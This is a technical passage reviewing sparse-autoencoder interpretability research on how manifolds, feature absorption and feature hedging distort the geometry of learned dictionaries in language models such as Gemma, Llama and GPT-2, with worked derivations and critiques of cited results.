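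They then let the length of the activations vary between 0.5 and 2, since real features fire with different intensities. The tiling stopped, and the loss levelled off at about $2m$ latents, which probably means the autoencoders learned a basis with one latent for each direction and one for its opposite. JumpReLU autoencoders behaved the same way.

With ideal strengths, an extra direction should lower the loss at these lengths too, so this seems to contradict the L1 result. The encoder is the likely explanation. To fire only within 5.74 degrees of its direction on a unit circle, a latent needs a threshold of 0.995 on its dot product with the activation. An activation of length 2 passes that threshold from as far as 60 degrees away, while one of length 0.5 never passes it. A fixed threshold therefore can't pick out a narrow slice of the plane when lengths vary. TopK ranks latents against each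 other, and doubling an activation hardly changes the ranking. Michaud and colleagues didn't train TopK autoencoders on these manifolds, so their reassuring result may not apply to those autoencoders.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, name three possible outcomes. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and fires on every input from the manifold. In shattering, each latent fires on its own region of the manifold, and the regions hardly overlap. Dilution lies between the two. Several latents fire at each point, neighbouring points share many of them, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

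They also prove that a dictionary can capture a manifold under idealised conditions. The dictionary must contain $k$ directions that span the manifold's $k$-dimensional subspace, and the absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must be below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle this limit is 1/3. Latents that capture a manifold in this way can't point in nearly the same direction, so a search for high cosines would miss them.

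To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built activations from 48 known manifolds. They used six variants of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, and placed them at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and an L0 between 3 and 25, then measured how well a few latents alone could rebuild each manifold. As L0 rose, the SAEs moved from shattering to capture, and then to dilution.

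It is less clear which L0 gives the best capture. Bhalla and colleagues place the peak near 4, but four active manifolds need 10 or 11 latents in total if each uses a full basis, and the paper's own grouping method works best at an L0 of 8 to 16. The test is also easier than a real network in one respect, because there is little superposition to untangle. The 48 subspaces have about 126 dimensions in total, so they nearly fit side by side in the 128 available.

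The experiments on a real network used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. Bhalla and colleagues collected activations for nine concepts, such as age, temperature, colour and year, mostly from template sentences in which only the value changed. For several concepts, they moved an activation in steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. This shows that the positions affect the model's predictions, but it is weaker evidence that they lie on a curve, because moving in a straight line between two unrelated directions could also change the predictions smoothly.

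They trained SAEs of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and none showed compact capture. Averaged over manifolds and SAEs, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents had passed the manifold's dimension, and they conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. However, using up to twice as many latents as dimensions is not a sign of dilution, because a basis of non-negative latents needs two per dimension when the manifold is centred on the origin. An SAE could also capture a few manifolds well without this showing in the average.

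Individual latents covered only part of a manifold. Much of this work took place at Goodfire, whose summary *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives temperature as an example. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the manifold, and one for extreme heat fires at the other. Someone who read the labels separately would see two weather topics and might miss the scale that connects them. The part a latent covers need not be continuous. On the manifold for calendar years, most SAEs learned latents for the final digit, which fire on every tenth year, as well as latents for the decade.

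### Grouping latents by when they fire

If a manifold is spread over many latents, an analyst needs a way to find the ones that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Each atom in a magnet points up or down, and neighbouring atoms tend to agree or disagree. Here each latent $i$ has a state $s_i$, which is +1 if the latent fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives every pattern of firing a probability:

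$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, with the states of all other latents held fixed. A coupling of 0.5, for example, multiplies the odds that one latent fires by $e^2$, or about 7.4, when the other is on.

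Holding the other latents fixed removes indirect links. Suppose a latent for "Monday" and a latent for "agenda" each tend to fire with a latent for meetings, and have no other connection. They would be correlated, but their coupling would be zero. Bhalla and colleagues ignore the sign of the couplings when they form groups, so two latents can end up in the same group because one is consistently off when the other is on. This matters for shattering, because the latents of a shattered manifold almost never fire together.

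They compared five measures of similarity on the Llama latents: decoder cosine, Ising coupling, correlation of activation strengths, pointwise mutual information (which compares how often two latents fire together with the rate expected by chance), and conditional co-activation (the probability that one latent fires given that another does). A good measure should give high values for latents in the same manifold and low values for latents in different manifolds. Ising coupling and conditional co-activation separated the manifolds most clearly, while decoder cosine and correlation of activation strengths failed to separate them.

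This test was small. It used three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) with three latents each, so only 9 of the 36 pairs belonged together. The choice of latents may also have put decoder cosine at a disadvantage. The paper's selection procedure picks the latent whose direction explains the most variance, removes that direction from the data, and repeats the search on what remains. On a circle covered by 32 latents, removing the direction at 0 degrees leaves only variation along 90 degrees, so the next latent chosen is about 90 degrees from the first. The cosine between the two is about 0, even though every latent on the circle has a cosine of 0.98 with its nearest neighbours.

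A strong negative Ising coupling can't show whether two latents lie on a shared curve, because other kinds of latents also exclude one another. Latents that divide a category, such as breeds of dog, do this, and so do a general latent and the specific latent that absorbs part of it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore also check that each group's activations vary mainly along a few dimensions. With a BatchTopK autoencoder, their method recovered the temperature, colour and political bias manifolds. It also found a group related to measurement error and imprecision in science, which is best treated as a hypothesis until someone tests it on the model.

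### Circles found by clustering directions

Two years earlier, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had successfully used decoder cosine in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* to find circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They reasoned that a sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using two latents at once for a two-dimensional feature. The SAE should instead learn many latents spread over the plane, close enough together to form a cluster.

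The simplest version of the method links every pair of decoder directions whose cosine similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. Another version uses spectral clustering, a more flexible way to divide a network of similarities. The method then rebuilds the activations using only the latents in one cluster and plots the results with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axes along which the points vary most. In GPT-2, days, months and years each formed a circle in the right order.

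The calendar order of the points is good evidence that the circles come from the network. If rotations and mirror images count as the same, seven days can go around a circle in 360 orders and twelve months in almost 20 million, so a random arrangement would rarely match the calendar. Engels and colleagues also changed the circular representations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day that comes a given number of days after another.

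A circle in a plot isn't enough to show that a feature needs two dimensions, so Engels et al. defined two ways in which a feature could be reducible. One is that some rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude. The other is that it combines parts that are never active together, like separate features for breeds of dog. Neither condition holds exactly in real data, so they measured how nearly each one holds. The cluster for days of the week was less reducible than typical clusters on both measures.

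The two papers can both be right because they use cosine similarity differently. Engels and colleagues only needed latents to be connected through a chain of close neighbours. On the ring of 32 latents, opposite latents have a cosine of −1 but still belong to the same cluster, because each latent has a cosine of 0.98 with the next. Bhalla and colleagues compared a few latents directly, without intermediate latents to link them.

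The day latents may also share a component outside the circle. Their circle appears on the second and third PCA axes, which suggests that the largest variation is something else, such as how strongly a token represents "day of the week" in general. If every latent contains such a component, the cosines between them rise. If it made up half of each direction's squared length, opposite points on the circle would have a cosine of 0 instead of −1.

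The training method could also matter. Engels and colleagues found their circles in SAEs trained with an L1-type penalty, which favours extra directions. Bhalla and colleagues used several designs, and when an SAE represents a manifold with a basis, there are no closely neighbouring directions to find.

Clustering latents by cosine similarity found few manifolds. Engels and colleagues looked at plots of 500 GPT-2 clusters and about 2,000 Mistral clusters, and in Mistral only the clusters for days and months were clearly interesting. They also tried grouping latents by how often they fire together, but found no interesting clusters. That fits with shattering, where the latents of one manifold rarely fire together, though an Ising model could still detect that pattern. Failing to find a cluster is weak evidence that the network has no manifold, although a cluster that passes these tests is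 good evidence of one.

### How much tiling happens in real dictionaries?

Tiling could also distort a dictionary by using up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. Michaud and colleagues model how an SAE divides $N$ latents among features. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that its loss is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is small, the loss keeps falling slowly as the SAE adds tiles.

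If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that the SAE discovers grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, doubling the dictionary increases the number of discovered features by about 62%, and the remaining new latents go to manifolds the SAE already represents. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features.

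Nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real network. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions. When the vectors varied in length, however, the loss levelled off so early that the problem disappeared. They leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way.

They also looked for direct signs of tiling in Gemma Scope, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Decoder directions had closer neighbours than random directions would, but very few were nearly identical. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In a dictionary of about 262,000 latents, none of these neighbours activated on a sample of over 250 million tokens. These pairs were leftovers from training and did not represent nearby points on a manifold. An L1 autoencoder trained on the image model Inception-v1 had many more close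 pairs, though some could be duplicates.

The Gemma result is evidence against fine tiling but not against coarse tiling. If eight latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, so a search for cosines near 1 would miss them.

Dalili and Mahdavi looked at clusters instead of single pairs. They grouped the directions in a Mistral-7B dictionary by linking those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, then counted how many dimensions held 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 1.67 latents per dimension in Mistral-7B and 2.18 in GPT-2, where they used spectral clustering. A set of perpendicular directions would have about 1.25, and the ring of 32 latents would have 16. Typical clusters therefore have some redundancy, but they don't much resemble a finely tiled curve.

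The amount of tiling may also vary from layer to layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured reconstruction error for 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows. They compared this rate with properties of the activations, including intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which the activations vary locally) and curvature (how far they bend away from a flat plane). Intrinsic dimension and curvature together predicted the rate in held-out blocks of layers better than any model based on depth alone.

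Dimension and curvature are correlated in real networks, so Zaher and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds where the two varied independently. For manifolds with at least 7 dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature explained only 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, 51% against 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. This is expected because their L0 of 32 exceeded the highest manifold dimension of 16, so they could use enough latents at once to form a full basis.

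The Gemma part of the study has weaker data. Most layers have only two dictionary sizes in common, and the amount of training differs with size. It also measures reconstruction error and does not measure angles directly. But the results suggest that a dictionary of 16,384 latents approximates some layers much more coarsely than others. A difference in neighbour cosines between two layers could therefore come from how well the dictionary fits each layer, even if the network organises its concepts the same way in both.

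### Latents with several dimensions

Another response is to change the autoencoder so that one unit can hold a whole subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi call their version SASA, for Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder. Its units are groups of decoder directions, with six per group in their main GPT-2 experiment. The encoder produces a vector of six numbers for each group, and only the 20 groups with the longest vectors stay active. The numbers in an active group can take any value, including negative ones, and the group counts once toward the 20 however many of its directions it uses. Another penalty shrinks dimensions that a group doesn't need. For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that the best solution puts the whole feature in one group.

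SASA was compared with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on GPT-2, using the same training data, 24,576 decoder directions and 120 active directions per token for each. To test whether a unit holds a whole concept, the experiment used units that detect a family such as weekdays and measured how accurately they predicted which member was present. One SASA group gave 86.2% accuracy, while up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE gave 68.9%. With four times as many directions, the gap was smaller, at 94.8% for SASA and 86.7% for the ordinary SAE. On these families, SASA also had less than half the feature absorption of TopK and BatchTopK, and about half that of Matryoshka.

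Despite these gains, SASA reconstructed activations less accurately than BatchTopK. On a scale where GPT-2's predictions score 100% with the original activations and 0% with activations set to zero, they scored 98.7% with SASA's reconstructions and 99.7% with BatchTopK's, so SASA lost about four times as much. The gap was larger in sparser codes. In dictionaries half the size with only 30 active directions, SASA scored 95.8% and BatchTopK 98.8%. SASA's groups were also somewhat harder to describe in words, scoring 83.2% on SAEBench's test of short descriptions, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for the other methods.

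In Mistral-7B, a single SASA group contains the months in a complete ring. Dalili and Mahdavi removed the part of the activation that lay in a group's subspace and measured the probability that the model would repeat a month named earlier in the prompt. Removing the subspace of the group that best detected months cut the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. The model therefore uses this subspace, although the test doesn't show whether the ring shape matters.

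Rotating the directions within a group, and the encoder to match, leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the angles between those directions mean little. A geometric analysis should instead compare the subspaces of different groups. Dalili and Mahdavi measured the overlap between two subspaces as the largest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Among the 500 most active groups in a GPT-2 dictionary, the median overlap was 0.131, about the same as for random subspaces of similar size.

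Plots of a group's contents can still mislead. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons. Dalili and Mahdavi show its months on a circle, but they fit the projection to move the months toward their calendar positions, using six coordinates to place only twelve points. Even if the months had random positions in the group, such a fit would account for about 55% of the variance in the target circle on average, so some calendar order would appear by chance.

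## How does absorption bring unrelated directions together?

Some features imply others. Every token for the word "short" starts with S, and every pig is a mammal. The general feature is called the parent and the specific one the child. In feature absorption, the child's latent supplies both directions while the parent's latent does not activate. This adds some of the parent's direction to the child's decoder direction. If one parent has many children, their decoder directions all move closer together.

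### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption in a toy model with four features, whose directions were perpendicular in 50 dimensions. Each feature had strength 1 whenever it was present. Feature 0 was present in 25% of activations and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an L1 autoencoder with four latents recovered all four. Then they made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, still in 5% of activations. The latent for feature 0 kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 learned a decoder direction that combined both features. The other two latents still matched their features.

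Their proof explains why. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the parent's direction and $\mathbf{c}$ the child's, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The two latents have these vectors:

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $\mathbf{p} - \delta\mathbf{c}$ | $\mathbf{p}$ |
| Child | $\mathbf{c}$ | $\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}$ |

If only the parent is present, the activation is $\mathbf{p}$. The parent's latent fires with strength 1, the child's stays silent, and the output is $\mathbf{p}$. If both are present, the activation is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. The parent's latent fires with strength $1 - \delta$ and the child's with strength 1, so the output is

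$$(1-\delta)\mathbf{p} + (\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so only the penalty can favour one value over another. If both features occur with probability $P_{\text{both}}$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $P_{\text{alone}}$, the average sum of strengths is

$$P_{\text{both}}(2-\delta) + P_{\text{alone}}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises and is lowest at full absorption. In the toy model it drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

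The proof overstates how much absorption reduces the sum of strengths in SAEs that keep decoder vectors at unit length, because the child's decoder vector here has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. With unit-length vectors, the sum on $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ falls from 2 to 1.41, as in the two-number example, instead of to 1. The sum still keeps decreasing until $\delta = 1$, so the conclusion holds.

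TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, but they limit how many latents can be active, and absorption frees one of those slots. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 12 features with an L0 of 2. An average of 2.14 features were active, slightly more than the autoencoder could represent with one latent each. Full absorption reduces the number of latents needed to 1.9. Absorption would be less useful in an autoencoder with spare slots.

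### What happens to the angles

Now give the parent two children, $\mathbf{c}_1$ and $\mathbf{c}_2$, with all three directions perpendicular. Scaled to unit length, the learned direction for each child is

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \frac{\mathbf{c}_i + \delta\mathbf{p}}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

The parent's direction is the only part that the two have in common, so the cosines are

$$\cos(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{d}_i) = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{d}_1, \mathbf{d}_2) = \frac{\delta^2}{1+\delta^2}$$

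The cosine between siblings is the square of the cosine between parent and child.

| Absorption $\delta$ | Parent–child cosine | Sibling cosine | Strength of parent's latent when a child is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |

With ten children and full absorption, all 45 pairs of siblings have a cosine of 0.50, and each child has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent. An analyst would see a tight cluster, although the network's own features are all perpendicular. The children might have nothing in common except the parent. For example, the directions for "snake", "sugar" and "Saturday" would all be close together because the words start with S.

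The network does represent these words as partly alike, since the activations $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}_1$ and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}_2$ also have a cosine of 0.50. Full absorption copies that similarity into the dictionary. It is a mistake to read each decoder direction as a single feature and conclude that the network's specific directions for "snake" and "sugar", $\mathbf{c}_1$ and $\mathbf{c}_2$, are similar.

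Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22 on an activation with both features at strength 1. These strengths fit a $\delta$ of about 0.78, which gives cosines of 0.62 between parent and child and 0.38 between siblings. In another variant, where the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the strengths were 1.05 and 0.67, which fit a $\delta$ of about 0.33 and give cosines of 0.31 and 0.10. So even a few exceptions to the rule that the child implies the parent can weaken the effect considerably.

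### The link disappears from firing patterns

Absorption also hides the real relation between parent and child features. In the toy model, the presence of the parent feature has a correlation of 0.40 with the presence of the child feature. After full absorption, their latents never fire together and have a correlation of −0.11. A method that groups latents by how often they fire together would therefore put the parent and child in different groups. Inspecting the parent's decoder direction would not reveal the problem, because absorption leaves that direction exactly right.

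A common test for parent–child pairs measures how often the parent's latent fires when the child's does. The rate is 100% without absorption and 0% with full absorption. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, show that false pairs can also pass this test. One latent fired on 20% of tokens and had no meaning they could identify, yet it passed as a parent of most of the more specific latents. Another latent, for words about time such as "weekdays" and "morning", passed as the parent of one that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat".

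Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition, which requires both decoder directions to align with the direction of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect when the child's latent fires. This rejects the false pairs, but it would also reject a true pair whose features are perpendicular. In the toy model, the direction that best separates $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ from the other inputs is $\mathbf{c}$, which has a cosine of 0 with the parent.

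### The case of "short"

The best-documented example in a language model is from a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b. One of its latents seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fails to fire on "short", although a linear probe shows that the activation contains the first letter. Another latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

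Chanin and colleagues tested whether the "short" latent carries the first letter. They prompted the model to name the first letter of "short", set one latent at a time to zero, and measured how much the model's score for S fell relative to the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered the score by more than 6, while removing any other latent lowered it by well under 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the letter from the part of this latent that lies along the probe's direction.

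The decoder direction of the "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. The "short" latent makes up the difference by firing about five times as strongly. Absorption is complete in that the main latent does not fire, but the cosine is far below the toy model's 0.71.

The two differ because the toy model gives parent and child the same strength. If the parent has strength $a$ and the child $m$, a latent that fully absorbs the parent has a cosine with it of

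$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+m^2}}$$

A cosine of 0.12 means the rest of the "short" latent is about eight times as large as its spelling component. This makes sense because the latent has to represent a whole word.

Two siblings that each have a cosine of 0.12 with the parent, and share nothing else, have a cosine of 0.014 with each other. Cosines between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.021, so nobody could distinguish such a pair from a random one. Most absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found have a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, which would give sibling cosines of at most about 0.02.

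These figures could be somewhat low, because the probe's direction may not be the one the network uses to store the feature. The main latent's cosine with the probe is only about 0.6. If the main latent has the true direction, the "short" latent's cosine with it could be around 0.2, and the sibling cosine around 0.04, which is still only about half of what a latent's nearest neighbour would reach by chance in a dictionary of this size.

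First-letter absorption is therefore too weak to explain visible clusters. The formula suggests that a parent that is strong relative to its children could have a larger effect. The language of a text may be such a parent, but nobody has measured this. Small effects can also add up, because one latent can absorb several parents. If two words share seven perpendicular parents, each with a cosine of 0.12 to both words' latents, the cosine between those latents is about 0.10, or nearly five standard deviations.

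### Can an analyst find a weak shared direction?

A direction that is undetectable in any one pair can be detectable in an average over many pairs. Ten siblings form 45 pairs, and the average cosine of 45 random pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so an average of 0.014 would be more than four standard deviations above zero.

The analyst has to know which latents are siblings to detect the component they share along their parent's direction. In a dictionary of 16,384 unit vectors spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, the squared components along any one axis add up to about 7. A hundred siblings, each with a cosine of 0.12 to the parent's direction, would add only 1.4 to that total. Real dictionaries are much less even, so a search without labels would probably miss the shared component.

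In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used known groups to look for shared directions in autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small open language model. They took families of nouns, such as types of fruit, from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories. They used the network's activations to compute a direction for each family and each member, then measured how well the dictionary matched these directions. Their theory predicts how the gap between a family's score and its members' average score varies between families. In families they had set aside for testing, the correlation with this prediction was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. None of 500 random reassignments of members to families gave a correlation as strong.

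This is good evidence that dictionaries contain some family structure, but not that absorption caused it. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the members of a family already share a direction in the network. Zhang and colleagues also use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which the dictionary keeps the parent and drops the children.

Their evidence against hedging, a median cosine of 0.94 between the encoder and decoder vectors of the relevant latents at layer 6, doesn't rule it out. According to *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, while a mismatch between them is a sign of absorption. That mismatch can also be tiny. The cosine is 0.71 in the toy model at full absorption, but above 0.99 for a latent like "short" if absorption is the only cause.

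### How common is absorption?

To measure absorption across many autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues first find the main latents for each letter. They then collect tokens on which all of these latents are inactive but the probe still detects the letter. They count a token as a case of absorption if removing one latent worsens the model's spelling far more than removing any other, and that latent has a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of these tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

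Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including all the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at the layers where the measure works. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. The mechanism would explain both trends. A wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, which can absorb the letter, and a lower L0 means fewer latents are active at once, so there is more benefit in using one fewer.

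Choosing a better L0 does not solve the problem. At low L0, the first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many tokens, while at high L0 they missed fewer but fired on many wrong ones. F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, and no autoencoder did as well as the probe.

The measure is conservative, because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents absorb the letter together. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the network has moved the letter to another token. Karvonen and colleagues use a score that covers all these cases. For each token, they add up how much the main latents contribute along the probe's direction, $M$, and how much the absorbing latents contribute, $A$. If the main latents fall short of the full amount in the activation, the score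 is

$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

and otherwise it is 0. With their published settings, every other active latent that points even slightly along the probe's direction counts as absorbing. Some of these overlaps must be accidental, so the score probably overstates absorption, and it isn't comparable with the earlier rate.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49, measured with the SAEBench tests, for a standard design: a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Even if that number is somewhat too high, absorption is clearly not a rare defect.

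### Tied weights

Absorption needs the encoder and decoder to differ, so a simple remedy may be a tied SAE, which uses the same vector to encode and decode each latent. For the parent's latent to fire on $\mathbf{p}$ but not on $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, its encoder vector must have a negative component along $\mathbf{c}$. With tied weights, the decoder vector has that component too, so whenever the parent occurs alone, the latent would subtract some of $\mathbf{c}$ from the reconstruction and increase the error.

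In toy models with an L1 penalty, tying the weights removes absorption, even when ten features share nine dimensions. In that case, though, the reconstruction is no longer perfect.

Tying the encoder and decoder weights doesn't necessarily prevent absorption with TopK. Suppose a tied autoencoder has $k = 1$ and the fully absorbed directions $\mathbf{p}$ and $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$. On $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, the child's latent scores 1.41 and the parent's scores 1, so only the child's fires. On $\mathbf{p}$, the parent's latent scores 1 and the child's 0.71, so only the parent's fires. Both reconstructions are perfect. The encoder weights don't need to suppress the parent's latent on $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, because TopK keeps only the highest-scoring latent.

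*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used tied weights in one of the first language-model SAEs, partly in the expectation that the direction that detects a feature would be much the same as the one that defines it. Later autoencoders mostly have separate encoder and decoder weights, and a feature's two vectors often differ a lot. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine of 0.57 between them. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* finds an average of about 0.8 for Gemma Scope autoencoders on most layers of Gemma-2-9B, and 0.55 on some early layers.

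Some of this difference between encoder and decoder is useful. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found that latents with close neighbours have lower encoder–decoder cosines, which is expected if the encoder must separate similar directions. Tying the weights would make latents like the three for base64 text fire on each other's inputs. None of these works measures how much absorption tying would prevent in a language model, so the evidence for this remedy comes mostly from toy models.

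### Matryoshka autoencoders

The better-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each made up of the first $m$ latents of the full one, and each has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents. The training loss adds up their errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2$$

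Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (The full loss also has a term that keeps latents from going dead.)

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent's latent but not the child's. On $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, its squared error is 1 if the parent's latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. The child's latent can't remove the extra error because it belongs to a later dictionary. This protects against absorption only when the parent and child first appear in different dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, so more than half of all latents appear only in the largest dictionary, and nothing stops these from absorbing one another.

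The results on Gemma-2-2b were still very good. Bussmann and colleagues compared a Matryoshka autoencoder with an ordinary BatchTopK one, both with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Main latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer with five nested dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka design often loses its advantage over other designs at an L0 above 200.

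The average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was also substantially lower in the Matryoshka autoencoders. In a separate comparison, Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions, and these explained 42% of the variance for Matryoshka and 55% for BatchTopK. Less splitting and fewer composite latents probably account for more of these differences than reduced absorption does. If "short" is typical, absorption adds only about 0.014 to the cosine between siblings, too little to have much effect on nearest neighbours.

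Low cosines also don't prove that a dictionary is better. *C²R* reports lower nearest-neighbour cosines than BatchTopK and Matryoshka, along with the lowest absorption. But its training penalty targets similar directions, so the low cosines are partly a direct result of the penalty.

Matryoshka autoencoders also introduce their own distortion, because their very small inner dictionaries are prone to feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* tests the extreme case of a single latent and two perpendicular features, where the parent occurs in 25% of activations and the child in a fifth of those. The latent mostly learns the parent, but its cosine with the child is roughly 0.24, about a quarter of its cosine with the parent. This matches the parent–child cosine in the table above for $\delta = 0.25$, but here the parent's latent has moved toward the child.

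In a full Matryoshka autoencoder, the larger dictionaries should partly correct this tilt, because they have a separate latent for the child. *Feature Hedging* proposes adjusting each dictionary's weight in the loss, which improves the balance but leaves some of both problems. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger dictionaries more weight, the network's predictions from the reconstructed activations became about as good as with BatchTopK, but absorption increased. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that another training run may not learn the same general latents, so an analyst who maps one Matryoshka dictionary still has to check the map against dictionaries from other runs.

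## How does the sparsity setting turn co-occurrence into geometric closeness?

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but many related features only tend to occur together. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, though either can appear without the other. Feature hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents, or too few active at once, and mixes correlated features. It can bring the decoder directions of such features closer together.

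### One latent for two features

The single-latent SAE from the previous section, which has to represent both a parent and a child feature, shows why hedging happens. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues calculate the SAE's loss when the parent occurs alone in 30% of activations and with its child in another 10%. Both features have strength 1, and the latent encodes and decodes with the same unit-length direction.

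If that direction lies at an angle $\theta$ from the parent, tilted toward the child, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ when the parent is alone and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both are present. The average error is

$$E(\theta) = P_{\text{alone}}\sin^2\theta + P_{\text{both}}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

and it is lowest where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2P_{\text{both}}}{P_{\text{alone}}}$$

With these frequencies, the best angle is 16.8 degrees. The latent then has a cosine of 0.29 with the child, and the error is 0.070, compared with 0.100 for a latent that points exactly at the parent. If the parent occurs alone in 10% of activations and with the child in 30%, the best angle is 40 degrees, almost halfway between the two. A small tilt reduces the overall error because it recovers part of the child whenever the child is present and adds very little error when the parent is alone.

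Reconstruction error causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss without an L1 penalty and with a penalty weight of 0.1, and the minimum appeared in the same place. By the formula above, the penalty does move the minimum toward the child, but by less than a fifth of a degree. It has so little effect because the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing the child in doesn't make the latent fire more often.

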